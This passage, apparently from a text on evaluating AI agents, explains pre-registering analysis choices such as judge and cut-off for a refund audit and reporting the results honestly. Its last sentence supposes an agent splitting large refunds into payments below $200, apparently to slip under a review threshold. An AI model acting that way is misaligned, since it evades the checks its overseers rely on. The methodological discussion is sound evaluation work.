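Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternative setups in advance and repeating each one. For the refund audit, the agency could register judge A with a cut-off of 7 as its main analysis and the other five rows as alternatives. It would then have to publish the results at a cut-off of 9, where the reminder shows no benefit. If someone later noticed in the transcripts that the agent had started splitting large refunds into payments below $200, the agency should report that as an unplanned finding and test it on new runs.
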